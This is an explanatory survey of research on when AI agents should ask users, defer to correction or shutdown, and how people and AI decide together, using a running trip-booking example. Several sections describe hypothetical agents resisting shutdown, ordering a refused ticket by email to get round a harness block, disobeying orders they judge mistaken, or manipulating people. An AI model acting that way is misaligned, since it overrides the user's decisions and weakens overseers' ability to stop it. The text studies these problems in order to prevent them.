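If the traveler doesn't answer, the trip agent takes the decision back and can either buy the ticket or let the fare go. The threshold of 0.75 then applies, so the agent should buy at p = 0.9. At p = 0.6 buying is worth −60, so it should let the fare go. The agent could also hold the refundable ticket, which would guarantee her a seat while she made up her mind, although the $450 fare might still disappear.

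### The Electric Elves in use

In the new version, Friday calculated the best action for every situation it might face, allowing for what could happen afterwards. A situation included the time, the user's location, who had control and how often the meeting had already moved. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. The researchers ruled out a fourth postponement.

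Their model gives these expected utilities for some simple strategies:

| Meeting and user's location | Friday decides at once | Friday asks, then decides | Friday asks, postpones, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

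The user had an active role in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Asking was very valuable when she was at her desk before the small meeting, but gained nothing when she was away before the large one. Asking and then waiting indefinitely never scored above −277. The researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grew exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the differences between their scores.

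When the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting in the model, Friday asked first in more situations, and then in fewer as the penalty kept rising. If the penalty was small, Friday could postpone without asking, and if it was very large, Friday clearly shouldn't postpone. Giving more weight to colleagues' time had a similar effect, because Friday eventually couldn't risk waiting for a slow reply. So higher stakes don't always justify more questions. In Horvitz's rule, a larger loss always favours asking over acting, but only because his users answer without a harmful delay.

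Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. The group also used agent-run auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings. The agents settled five of the seven auctions on their own, and a person settled the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as having a first-time visitor.

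None of the four early mistakes happened again. Most of the remaining errors were cases where Friday asked a few minutes earlier than it needed to. However, users felt they had less privacy, and some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and delay the meeting. The group later returned to the project in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), which discusses privacy and office norms as well as autonomy.

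Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were themselves users of the system they were assessing, had no comparison group and changed several things at once. A large penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting might have prevented two of the four mistakes without any elaborate sequence of steps. For the auctions, they found that three lines of code could replace the whole planning method. The code gave the team leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. In tests on old records, it closed auctions within a few hours of when the full planner had. The planner was more useful for meetings, where the user's location and the harm done by waiting varied a lot.

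### How accurate the probability must be

These rules work only if p is calibrated, which means that people want about 90% of the purchases an agent considers 90% likely to be wanted. Suppose the trip agent is 98% sure about the $450 ticket, but people want such tickets only 90% of the time. It will buy without asking, which is worth 60 on average, even though asking would be worth 80.

One person would take a long time to discover an error like this from her own experience. To be reasonably confident that the agent is right at least 97% of the time, she would have to see it make about 90 purchases in a row without a mistake.

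Half of LookOut's original training messages were relevant to scheduling, probably a much higher share than in most people's mail. If only one message in ten is relevant, a classifier that assumes half are will give a score of 0.9 to messages that have a 50% chance of being relevant. Learning from the user's own mail, as LookOut did, can reduce this error.

An agent can be calibrated without complete information. The trip agent has no way to tell that the researcher's father is ill, but it could estimate how often trips like hers fall through for reasons that never appear in anyone's mail or calendar. If this happens to one trip in 20, p should never go above 0.95 while she is silent. That is below the threshold of 0.97, so the agent should always ask before it buys the non-refundable ticket.

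### Putting numbers on losses and interruptions

Most people could not say whether an unwanted ticket is worth −300 or −200 to them, but often the exact number isn't important. If the loss is anywhere between 100 and 1,000, the upper threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.99, and an agent that is 60% sure should ask in every case. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes to the penalties they had chosen made little difference to what Friday did, although other starting values would have made Friday much more sensitive to such changes.

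Users of the Electric Elves preferred to give rules. Some told Friday never to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others told it not to act alone in certain situations. The researchers combined all the users' rules into a set of ten and applied them to a version with 2,760 situations. The rules excluded 1,180 but left Friday with a great many possible strategies. Rules like these protect people from outcomes they can name in advance, but the agent still needs to estimate how bad other outcomes would be.

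The harm from an interruption is harder to measure because it depends on the timing and on which effects are counted. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people made up for interruptions by working faster, but felt more stress, which a measure based only on time would miss. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who is passed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Their model leaves out this effect because it considers a single decision in isolation.

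The rule can also lead to strange choices when asking is very disruptive. If waking the researcher at 3 a.m. counts as a loss of 50, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. At p = 0.9, it would ask her during the day but buy the ticket without asking at night, because she is asleep. In most cases it should wait until morning. The basic rule doesn't include that option, though Horvitz did suggest putting off a service until a better time.

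Finally, the calculation holds only if she answers correctly. Suppose she carelessly approves one in five of the tickets she doesn't want. Asking about an unwanted ticket is then worth −70 on average instead of −10, and the agent shouldn't ask until p reaches about 0.44. Proposing something she probably doesn't want is risky if she tends to click "yes". Estimating how often people do this requires evidence on oversight.

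### Whether language-model agents notice what is missing

A language-model agent usually has no explicit p and no thresholds. The model decides whether to ask the way it decides everything else, by producing text. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information hidden. For example, a database task might be to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick".

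The agents could use a tool to ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human gave the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. Below, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that were relevant |
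|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
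| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The drop in tasks solved overstates how poor the agents' judgement was, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each gap 60% of the time would find all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time, if the gaps are independent. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it was still low. On the programming tasks, every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date.

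The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked too few questions and started work based on a guess. On database tasks, Gemini found far more of the gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues also describe runs in which a model detected that it was uncertain and still got the answer wrong. Such an agent needs a better way to act on its uncertainty, because a more accurate p would not be enough.

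The harness also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes information from 48 tasks or makes it ambiguous, found that the same harness change could help one model and harm another. So developers can't assume a way of asking that suits one model will suit its successor.

### Asking at the right moment

An agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss gaps it would find later. Trinh and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the database. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps only became visible once the agent had begun to work.

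But an answer loses value as work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − C(t)), where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. If the trip agent searches for flights before learning which week the researcher means, it has wasted a search. If it has also bought the $450 ticket, the answer comes too late to save the money.

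Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of missing information declines as an agent works, by supplying it at fixed points in 84 incomplete tasks. In one set of short tool-using tasks, agents succeeded 80% of the time with a complete request and 40% with an unclear goal. Explaining the goal 10% of the way through raised success to 78%. Explaining it 30% of the way through raised success only to 50%, and at 70% it made no difference. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

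The abstract presents this steep decline as a general finding, but it is based on 18 combinations of task and model. On a set of software-repair tasks, success still rose from 46% to 71% when the agent learned the goal with 90% of the work complete. Most of the results also don't support the abstract's claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Asking early is probably a good default, but a late answer is often still useful if the agent can revise its work.

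The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is odd because every task had something missing, although agents could complete some of them anyway. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions against 3%), but the models differ in too many ways for this to show that asking less is better.

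### Teaching agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to do this either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They instead trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. This is close to Horvitz's idea of asking when the answer is worth having, except that the model learns the value of an answer from examples.

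Training can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a trained model that matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The model prioritised questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. People could more easily answer questions about behaviour they could observe than about a program's internal state. The trip agent should similarly ask "Could anything stop you from travelling that week?" rather than "What is the probability that you will cancel?"

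An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes this response to a vague request from asking and from failing to notice the problem. Stating an assumption works well for minor, reversible steps. If the agent writes "I've held a seat for 4 March", the researcher can see that it has misread "3/4" and correct it at no cost. If the agent had already bought a non-refundable ticket, she would see the mistake too late to get the money back.

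Trained agents still misjudge when to ask. In one test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across all instructions, vague or clear, it was right about whether to ask roughly 84% of the time. The instructions were not purchases, but a developer who wants the trip agent to be right 97% of the time before it spends $450 has good reason to make the harness stop every non-refundable payment.

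## When an agent should give way to a person's correction

A harness that stops every non-refundable payment can block only payments made through its own payment tool. Suppose the trip agent can also email the university's travel office, which buys tickets for staff on account. If the researcher refuses the $450 ticket, the agent could still order it by email. An agent whose only goal is a cheap seat has a reason to do so, because it will reach that goal less often if she can stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the general problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Any goal that an agent can't reach while switched off gives it a reason to resist a stop command, even if it has no survival instinct.

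An agent defers when it could act but instead lets a person decide or accepts their correction. Researchers have tried to give agents a reason to defer, either by making them unsure what people want or by building acceptance of correction into their goals.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent's goal is to do what is best for her, and it has three options:

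- It acts at once, without letting her stop it, and she gets U.
- It switches itself off, and she gets 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. She either allows the action and gets U, or switches the agent off and gets 0.

Suppose she never errs. She allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0, so waiting gives her the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

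E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is better than acting if U might be negative, and better than switching off if U might be positive.

In the previous section's invented example, a wanted ticket was worth 100 and an unwanted one −300. If the agent is 99% sure that the researcher wants the ticket, buying it is worth 96 on average and deferring to her is worth 99. The difference is 3 because she prevents a 1% chance of losing 300. It shrinks as the agent becomes surer and disappears when the agent is certain. Unlike Horvitz's rule, the off-switch game subtracts nothing for asking her.

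The person's decision about whether to switch the agent off is valuable because it depends on U, the value of the agent's action to her. Lightning would switch the agent off as often before a good action as before a bad one, so the agent would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

The proof assumes that the person knows U, never errs and can answer without time or effort, and that there is only one decision. It also assumes that the agent already pursues her interests, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to do so as a difficult open problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

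### When the person makes mistakes

A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not have an off switch that the child can use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deferring to a person can be a bad idea when that person makes bad decisions.

Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its gain if it is good and L its loss if it is bad. The person approves a share a of good actions and catches a share c of bad ones. (In the previous section, c was the burden of asking.)

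| Option | Action is good | Action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | G | −L | pG − (1 − p)L |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | aG | −(1 − c)L | paG − (1 − p)(1 − c)L |

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of deferring leaves (1 − p)cL − p(1 − a)G. If acting is the agent's alternative, deferring is better exactly when

(1 − p)cL > p(1 − a)G.

The left side is the loss her corrections prevent on average, and the right side is the gain she gives up by stopping good actions. If the agent would otherwise switch itself off, deferring is better when paG > (1 − p)(1 − c)L.

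A person who approves everything has a = 1 and c = 0. Both sides of the main condition are then 0, so deferring to her has the same result as acting directly. In this model, her approval neither does harm nor gives protection.

Now suppose the stakes are equal, so G = L, and she makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate e. The condition becomes (1 − p)(1 − e) > pe, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. The agent should defer if e is below 0.4 when p = 0.6, but only if e is below 0.05 when p = 0.95. If the stakes are 100 and she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring raises the expected value from 20 to 50 at p = 0.6 but lowers it from 90 to 85 at p = 0.95.

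So the more reliable an agent becomes, the more accurate a person must be for her corrections to help. The required accuracy can be much lower when a wrong purchase loses more than a right one gains. For the $450 ticket, the loss is three times the gain. If p is 0.95 and the researcher catches 80% of unwanted tickets, deferring is better as long as she rejects fewer than about 13% of the tickets she would want. A later section covers experiments on whether people do that well.

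*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the original game to other beliefs and error rates. The printed theorem has a mistake in one of the error rates, but the last line of the proof gives the value of deferring shown in the table above.

That formula uses the average gain and the average loss, so it is accurate only if the person is as likely to miss a large loss as a small one. Suppose half of the unwanted tickets lose 20 and half lose 580, for an average of 300. If she catches 60% of the small losses and all of the large ones, c is 0.8, and the formula gives 240 as the loss she prevents per unwanted ticket. She actually prevents 296. For someone who notices small, familiar problems but misses rare, expensive ones, the formula would overestimate the losses prevented.

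Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the agent's best alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random.

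In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the agent defer more but also made it less useful to the person, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so a developer has reason not to make it as unsure as possible, even though the formula might tempt them to.

### What an agent can gain by disobeying

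*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that learns a person's preferences from her orders. In each round, she orders an action and the agent either follows the order or does something else. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong action. The agent uses her orders to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature of an action, such as price or travel time.

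Milli and colleagues compared this learning agent with one that follows every order. If the learning agent has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, its expected result is at least as good as the obedient agent's in every round. The two agents behave identically only if she never errs. Over many rounds, the learning agent comes to do what she would have ordered if she made no mistakes, so it obeys only her good orders. If she is less reliable, it eventually gains more from disobeying her, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

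For example, the researcher might avoid early flights on 50 trips and then order a 6 a.m. flight when she means 6 p.m. An agent that books the evening flight disobeys her order but gets her the flight she wants. In the model, the agent can only obey or disobey, but a real agent could ask whether she meant 6 p.m. The result therefore shows that following every order is not always best, but not that an agent should override orders without checking.

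The gain from letting an agent disobey also depends on its model of what the person might want. In the simulations, an agent whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. An agent whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient agent.

Suppose the trip agent compares tickets only by price and travel time, and assumes that less of each is better. The researcher orders the refundable $700 ticket, although a $450 ticket is available for the same flight. No weighting of price and time makes the $700 ticket the better choice, so the agent treats her order as a mistake and buys the cheaper one. Further orders won't correct this, because the agent's model doesn't include refundability.

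Even a person who never errs may not reveal her goal through her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for actions that are best under two different goals. If the researcher picks a refundable morning flight, she may want the flexibility or the early arrival, and that choice alone can't make the agent certain which she wants.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent's model is missing features. The agent obeys every order during a trial period and records whether it would have followed each one if it had received no earlier orders. With a suitable method of estimation, it should follow almost any first order that some set of preferences could explain. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing features and it should keep obeying. In a simulation with ten trial orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did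 not worsen them otherwise. Milli and colleagues recommend that agents err on the side of obedience for now and learn in the long term when to disobey.

### Errors that stop an agent from deferring

In the off-switch proof, an agent has a positive reason to defer only if it thinks the action might be bad. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programming error can remove that reason. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game.

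In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only she knows which case she is in. The agent's program also has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate 54 instead of −50.

The faulty agent is still unsure which case applies, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action in either case. It therefore takes that action whatever she orders, even if she orders it to shut down. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected result is negative however well she gives orders. In the condition above, the faulty agent sets p to 1, which makes the left side 0. Any chance that she would wrongly stop it then makes acting look better.

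The result changes if the developer hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The person first orders the safe action. A working agent obeys, and she gets 1. A faulty agent starts the risky action, but she shuts it down before the loss occurs, so she gets 0. On average she gets 0.9.

Hard-coding an agent to obey a stop command fails if the agent finds a way to act without ever receiving the command. The trip agent might email the travel office before the researcher is likely to object, and pressing a stop button afterwards would be too late.

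Milli and colleagues' test would also miss some such errors. Carey describes an agent that confuses two actions, recording both under one label and always performing the worse one. For instance, the trip agent might record both "hold a ticket" and "buy a ticket" as "get a ticket". Each time the researcher holds a ticket, the agent correctly predicts that she will "get a ticket", so it passes the test. Once it starts acting alone, it buys tickets when she would have held them.

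Carey wants developers to put shutdown in a small, simple module that they can verify, so that it works even if the rest of the agent's goals and beliefs are badly wrong. The agent should also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. For the trip agent, the harness could serve as the module by refusing every tool call after the researcher presses a stop button, regardless of what the model has inferred about her wishes. But the harness can't give the model a reason to leave the button alone, so that reason has to come from the agent's goals.

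### Building in acceptance of correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already argued that uncertainty alone would not be enough. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
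- preserve their ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or creates other agents

Their example of the problem with uncertainty is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent might instead investigate which drugs satisfy people most, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The whole goal is wrong, but the agent is uncertain only about its details, so no answer to its questions would lead it to a different goal.

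Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. They started with one score for doing the job well and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press. If the shutdown score is too high, the agent gains by causing the press, and an agent that can't reach the button might do harm to make someone else press it.

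One remedy, called utility indifference, adjusts the agent's score if someone presses its shutdown button, so that the agent expects the same score it would have expected without the press. The agent then has no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it by ordinary means.

That remedy fails in two ways. First, the agent has no reason to make other agents obey the button. If the trip agent passes the hotel search to another agent, it won't spend even a second making sure the researcher's stop command reaches that agent too.

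Second, the compensation can reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. The compensation for a press equals the score the agent expects without one, so the agent now gets 10 after tails too.

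Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew how to satisfy all their requirements for an agent that accepts correction. They still wanted agents to have no incentive to resist correction, because an agent with such an incentive might eventually find a way around whatever prevents it from resisting.

### When the agent and the person know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an agent may do better by not deferring to the person, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

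In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the agent knows which. Running it has these values, while not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
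|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for the person's decision, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average value of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This gives an expected value of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but the expected value rises to 1.75.

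The agent could also tell her which kind of code it has. She would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. This is a good reason for the agent to include what it knows in an approval prompt. The researcher can decide better if the agent states there that the $450 ticket is non-refundable and that its connection requires a transit visa.

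Partial improvements in what the person can see or what the agent can tell her can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best agent always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it waits for only one of the two kinds of code. The expected value rises from 1 to 1.33, which benefits them both, but she has fewer chances to stop the agent. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one message to those the agent can send makes it wait far less often.

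More information never lowers the best result the person and the agent can achieve together, but it can lower their actual result if the person ignores what they could learn from the agent's decision to ask. These findings assume that the two share a goal, that asking the person has no downside, and that there is only one round. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the second assumption by studying when to use a limited amount of human oversight, and it does not require the agent to be unsure what people want.

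### Deference without uncertainty

Several recent proposals return to Soares and colleagues' aim of building acceptance of correction into an agent's goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this agent as neutral between courses of action that last different lengths of time. A trip agent of this kind could prefer one ticket to another within a working day of fixed length, but have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at five. It would not need to be uncertain about what the researcher wants.

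Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives the agent several goals in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at its task can make up for a failure of safety. The safety goals include keeping the off switch working, being truthful and avoiding irreversible harm. Nayebi proves that this guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The ordering resembles Weld and Etzioni's absolute conditions and may be just as rigid. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might waste resources repeatedly checking that behaviour.

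Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. An agent that acquires a dangerous ability might then use it to shut itself down, which would alert its developers. The agent might instead manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues feared, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection.

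*Corrigibility Transformation* claims to convert any goal into one that accepts correction, so nobody would have to specify human interests first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead argues for combining approaches. "Non-Archimedean" describes goals like Nayebi's, where no amount of one benefit can outweigh another.

These results are mostly about idealised agents whose preferences a designer can specify exactly. Developers shape a language model's behaviour through training and instructions, and they can't inspect its preferences to check that a theorem applies. A proof of corrigibility is therefore weaker evidence about the trip agent than a test in which someone tells it to stop halfway through a booking.

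Such a test also needs a definition of stopping. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement depend on the situation, because the best response to a shutdown request may vary. It also allows an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues' rule against causing the shutdown button to be pressed would forbid this.

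Soares and colleagues described a similar problem with an agent controlling construction machinery, where halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby. If the researcher presses stop after the trip agent has released her old seat but before it has reserved a new one, an immediate halt leaves her without a flight. A developer could let the agent restore the old reservation before stopping, provided the harness blocks every other action.

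## Whether people and agents decide better together than alone

A person's corrections help an agent only if the person is right in cases where the agent is wrong. If the two make different mistakes, they might do better together than either could alone, which researchers call complementarity.

Complementarity, in which a person and an agent decide better together than either does alone, is a demanding standard. Suppose a person decides correctly 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help from an agent that is correct 80% of the time by itself. The agent has helped her, but she would have done better still by leaving every decision to it. The formal definition in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also allows the team to reach an answer that neither member first proposed, so complementarity involves more than choosing whom to believe.

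### Dividing the cases

Suppose a university's travel office handles equal numbers of routine and unusual bookings, and the agent and the person are good at different ones (the figures are invented):

| Who decides | Routine bookings right | Unusual bookings right | All bookings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Person | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Agent on routine, person on unusual | 95% | 85% | 90% |

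The person and the agent each score 82.5% alone. Giving every booking to whichever of them handles that kind better raises the score to 90%, but someone has to recognise which bookings are unusual. If they sort a share s of each kind correctly, the team scores 75 + 15s per cent. Sorting correctly 80% of the time gives 87%, and sorting by coin toss gives 82.5%, the same as either member alone.

Now suppose a new model raises the agent's score on unusual bookings from 70% to 84%. The agent alone then gets 89.5% of all bookings right. Perfect allocation still gives 90%, but the sorter must sort about 94% of bookings correctly for the team to beat the agent. A person can be better than the agent at half the work and still add almost nothing, because sorting errors cancel out the gain.

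The 90% is the most that sorting cases by type can achieve. The original pair would reach about 97% if both members answered every case, their mistakes were independent, and somebody could always tell which answer was right. Some studies report this higher limit as a team's potential, but reaching it requires knowing the right answer whenever the two disagree.

### Learning to defer

Methods for learning to defer try to learn the allocation from data. A program that sorts cases into n categories gets one extra option, passing the case to an expert. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the usual penalty for deferring, which is β for consulting the expert, plus α if the expert is wrong. If α and the penalty for the program's own mistakes are both 1, the program should defer when its chance of error exceeds the expert's by more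 than β. In the original pair, the agent would never defer on a routine booking. On an unusual one, it errs 30% of the time and the person 15%, so it should defer if β is below 0.15.

In an older method, rejection learning, the program hands over the cases it is unsure about, no matter who receives them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods. At each rate of deferral, the program that had learned to defer was more accurate, because it adapted to the decision maker's strengths and weaknesses. Its best versions also outperformed both the decision maker and an ordinary classifier. The difference between the methods matters when the program and the person find the same cases hard. If the trip agent is unsure about rail connections in a country the researcher has never visited, asking her to choose one won't help much.

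In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train a program to defer to an expert, using samples of the expert's decisions. The program learns one function that makes predictions and another that determines whether to defer. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so the training minimises a smoother substitute. They prove that, given enough data, this leads to the right division of cases between the program and the expert.

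A travel office with thousands of past bookings might have enough data, but a researcher who takes four trips a year does not. Her accuracy may also change as she gets used to the agent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on some of these difficulties, including missing samples of the expert's decisions, conditions that change over time, and limits on each expert's workload.

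### The average result across experiments

The broadest test of complementarity is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

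| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

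AI systems usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence is stronger for a difference between creating content and making decisions.

Two of three tasks that shared a design in one experiment show how much it matters whether people or the AI are better alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's answer. This is plausible, because someone who accepted suggestions at random would score between the person and the AI, never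 above both. But the experiment did not vary people's skill separately from the task, so other differences between bird photographs and hotel reviews could also explain the result.

The meta-analysis mostly measures what happens when people see an AI's suggestion and may overrule it, as with an approval prompt. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. The negative overall average is therefore limited evidence against teamwork in general, and provides little evidence about dividing cases well between people and AI.

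The comparison with the better member also assumes that somebody knows who that is. A person who had to choose between herself and the AI for the hotel reviews without knowing which was better would average 64%, so the team's 69% would be an improvement. The researcher may not know whether she or a new trip agent is better, but she will after a few hundred bookings by people like her.

### Newer systems

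Most of those experiments took place before language models became common and used AI systems that predicted or classified. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with data up to 26 October 2026. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and in those the team again did worse (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

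Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as in the travel-office example. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The analysis also made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

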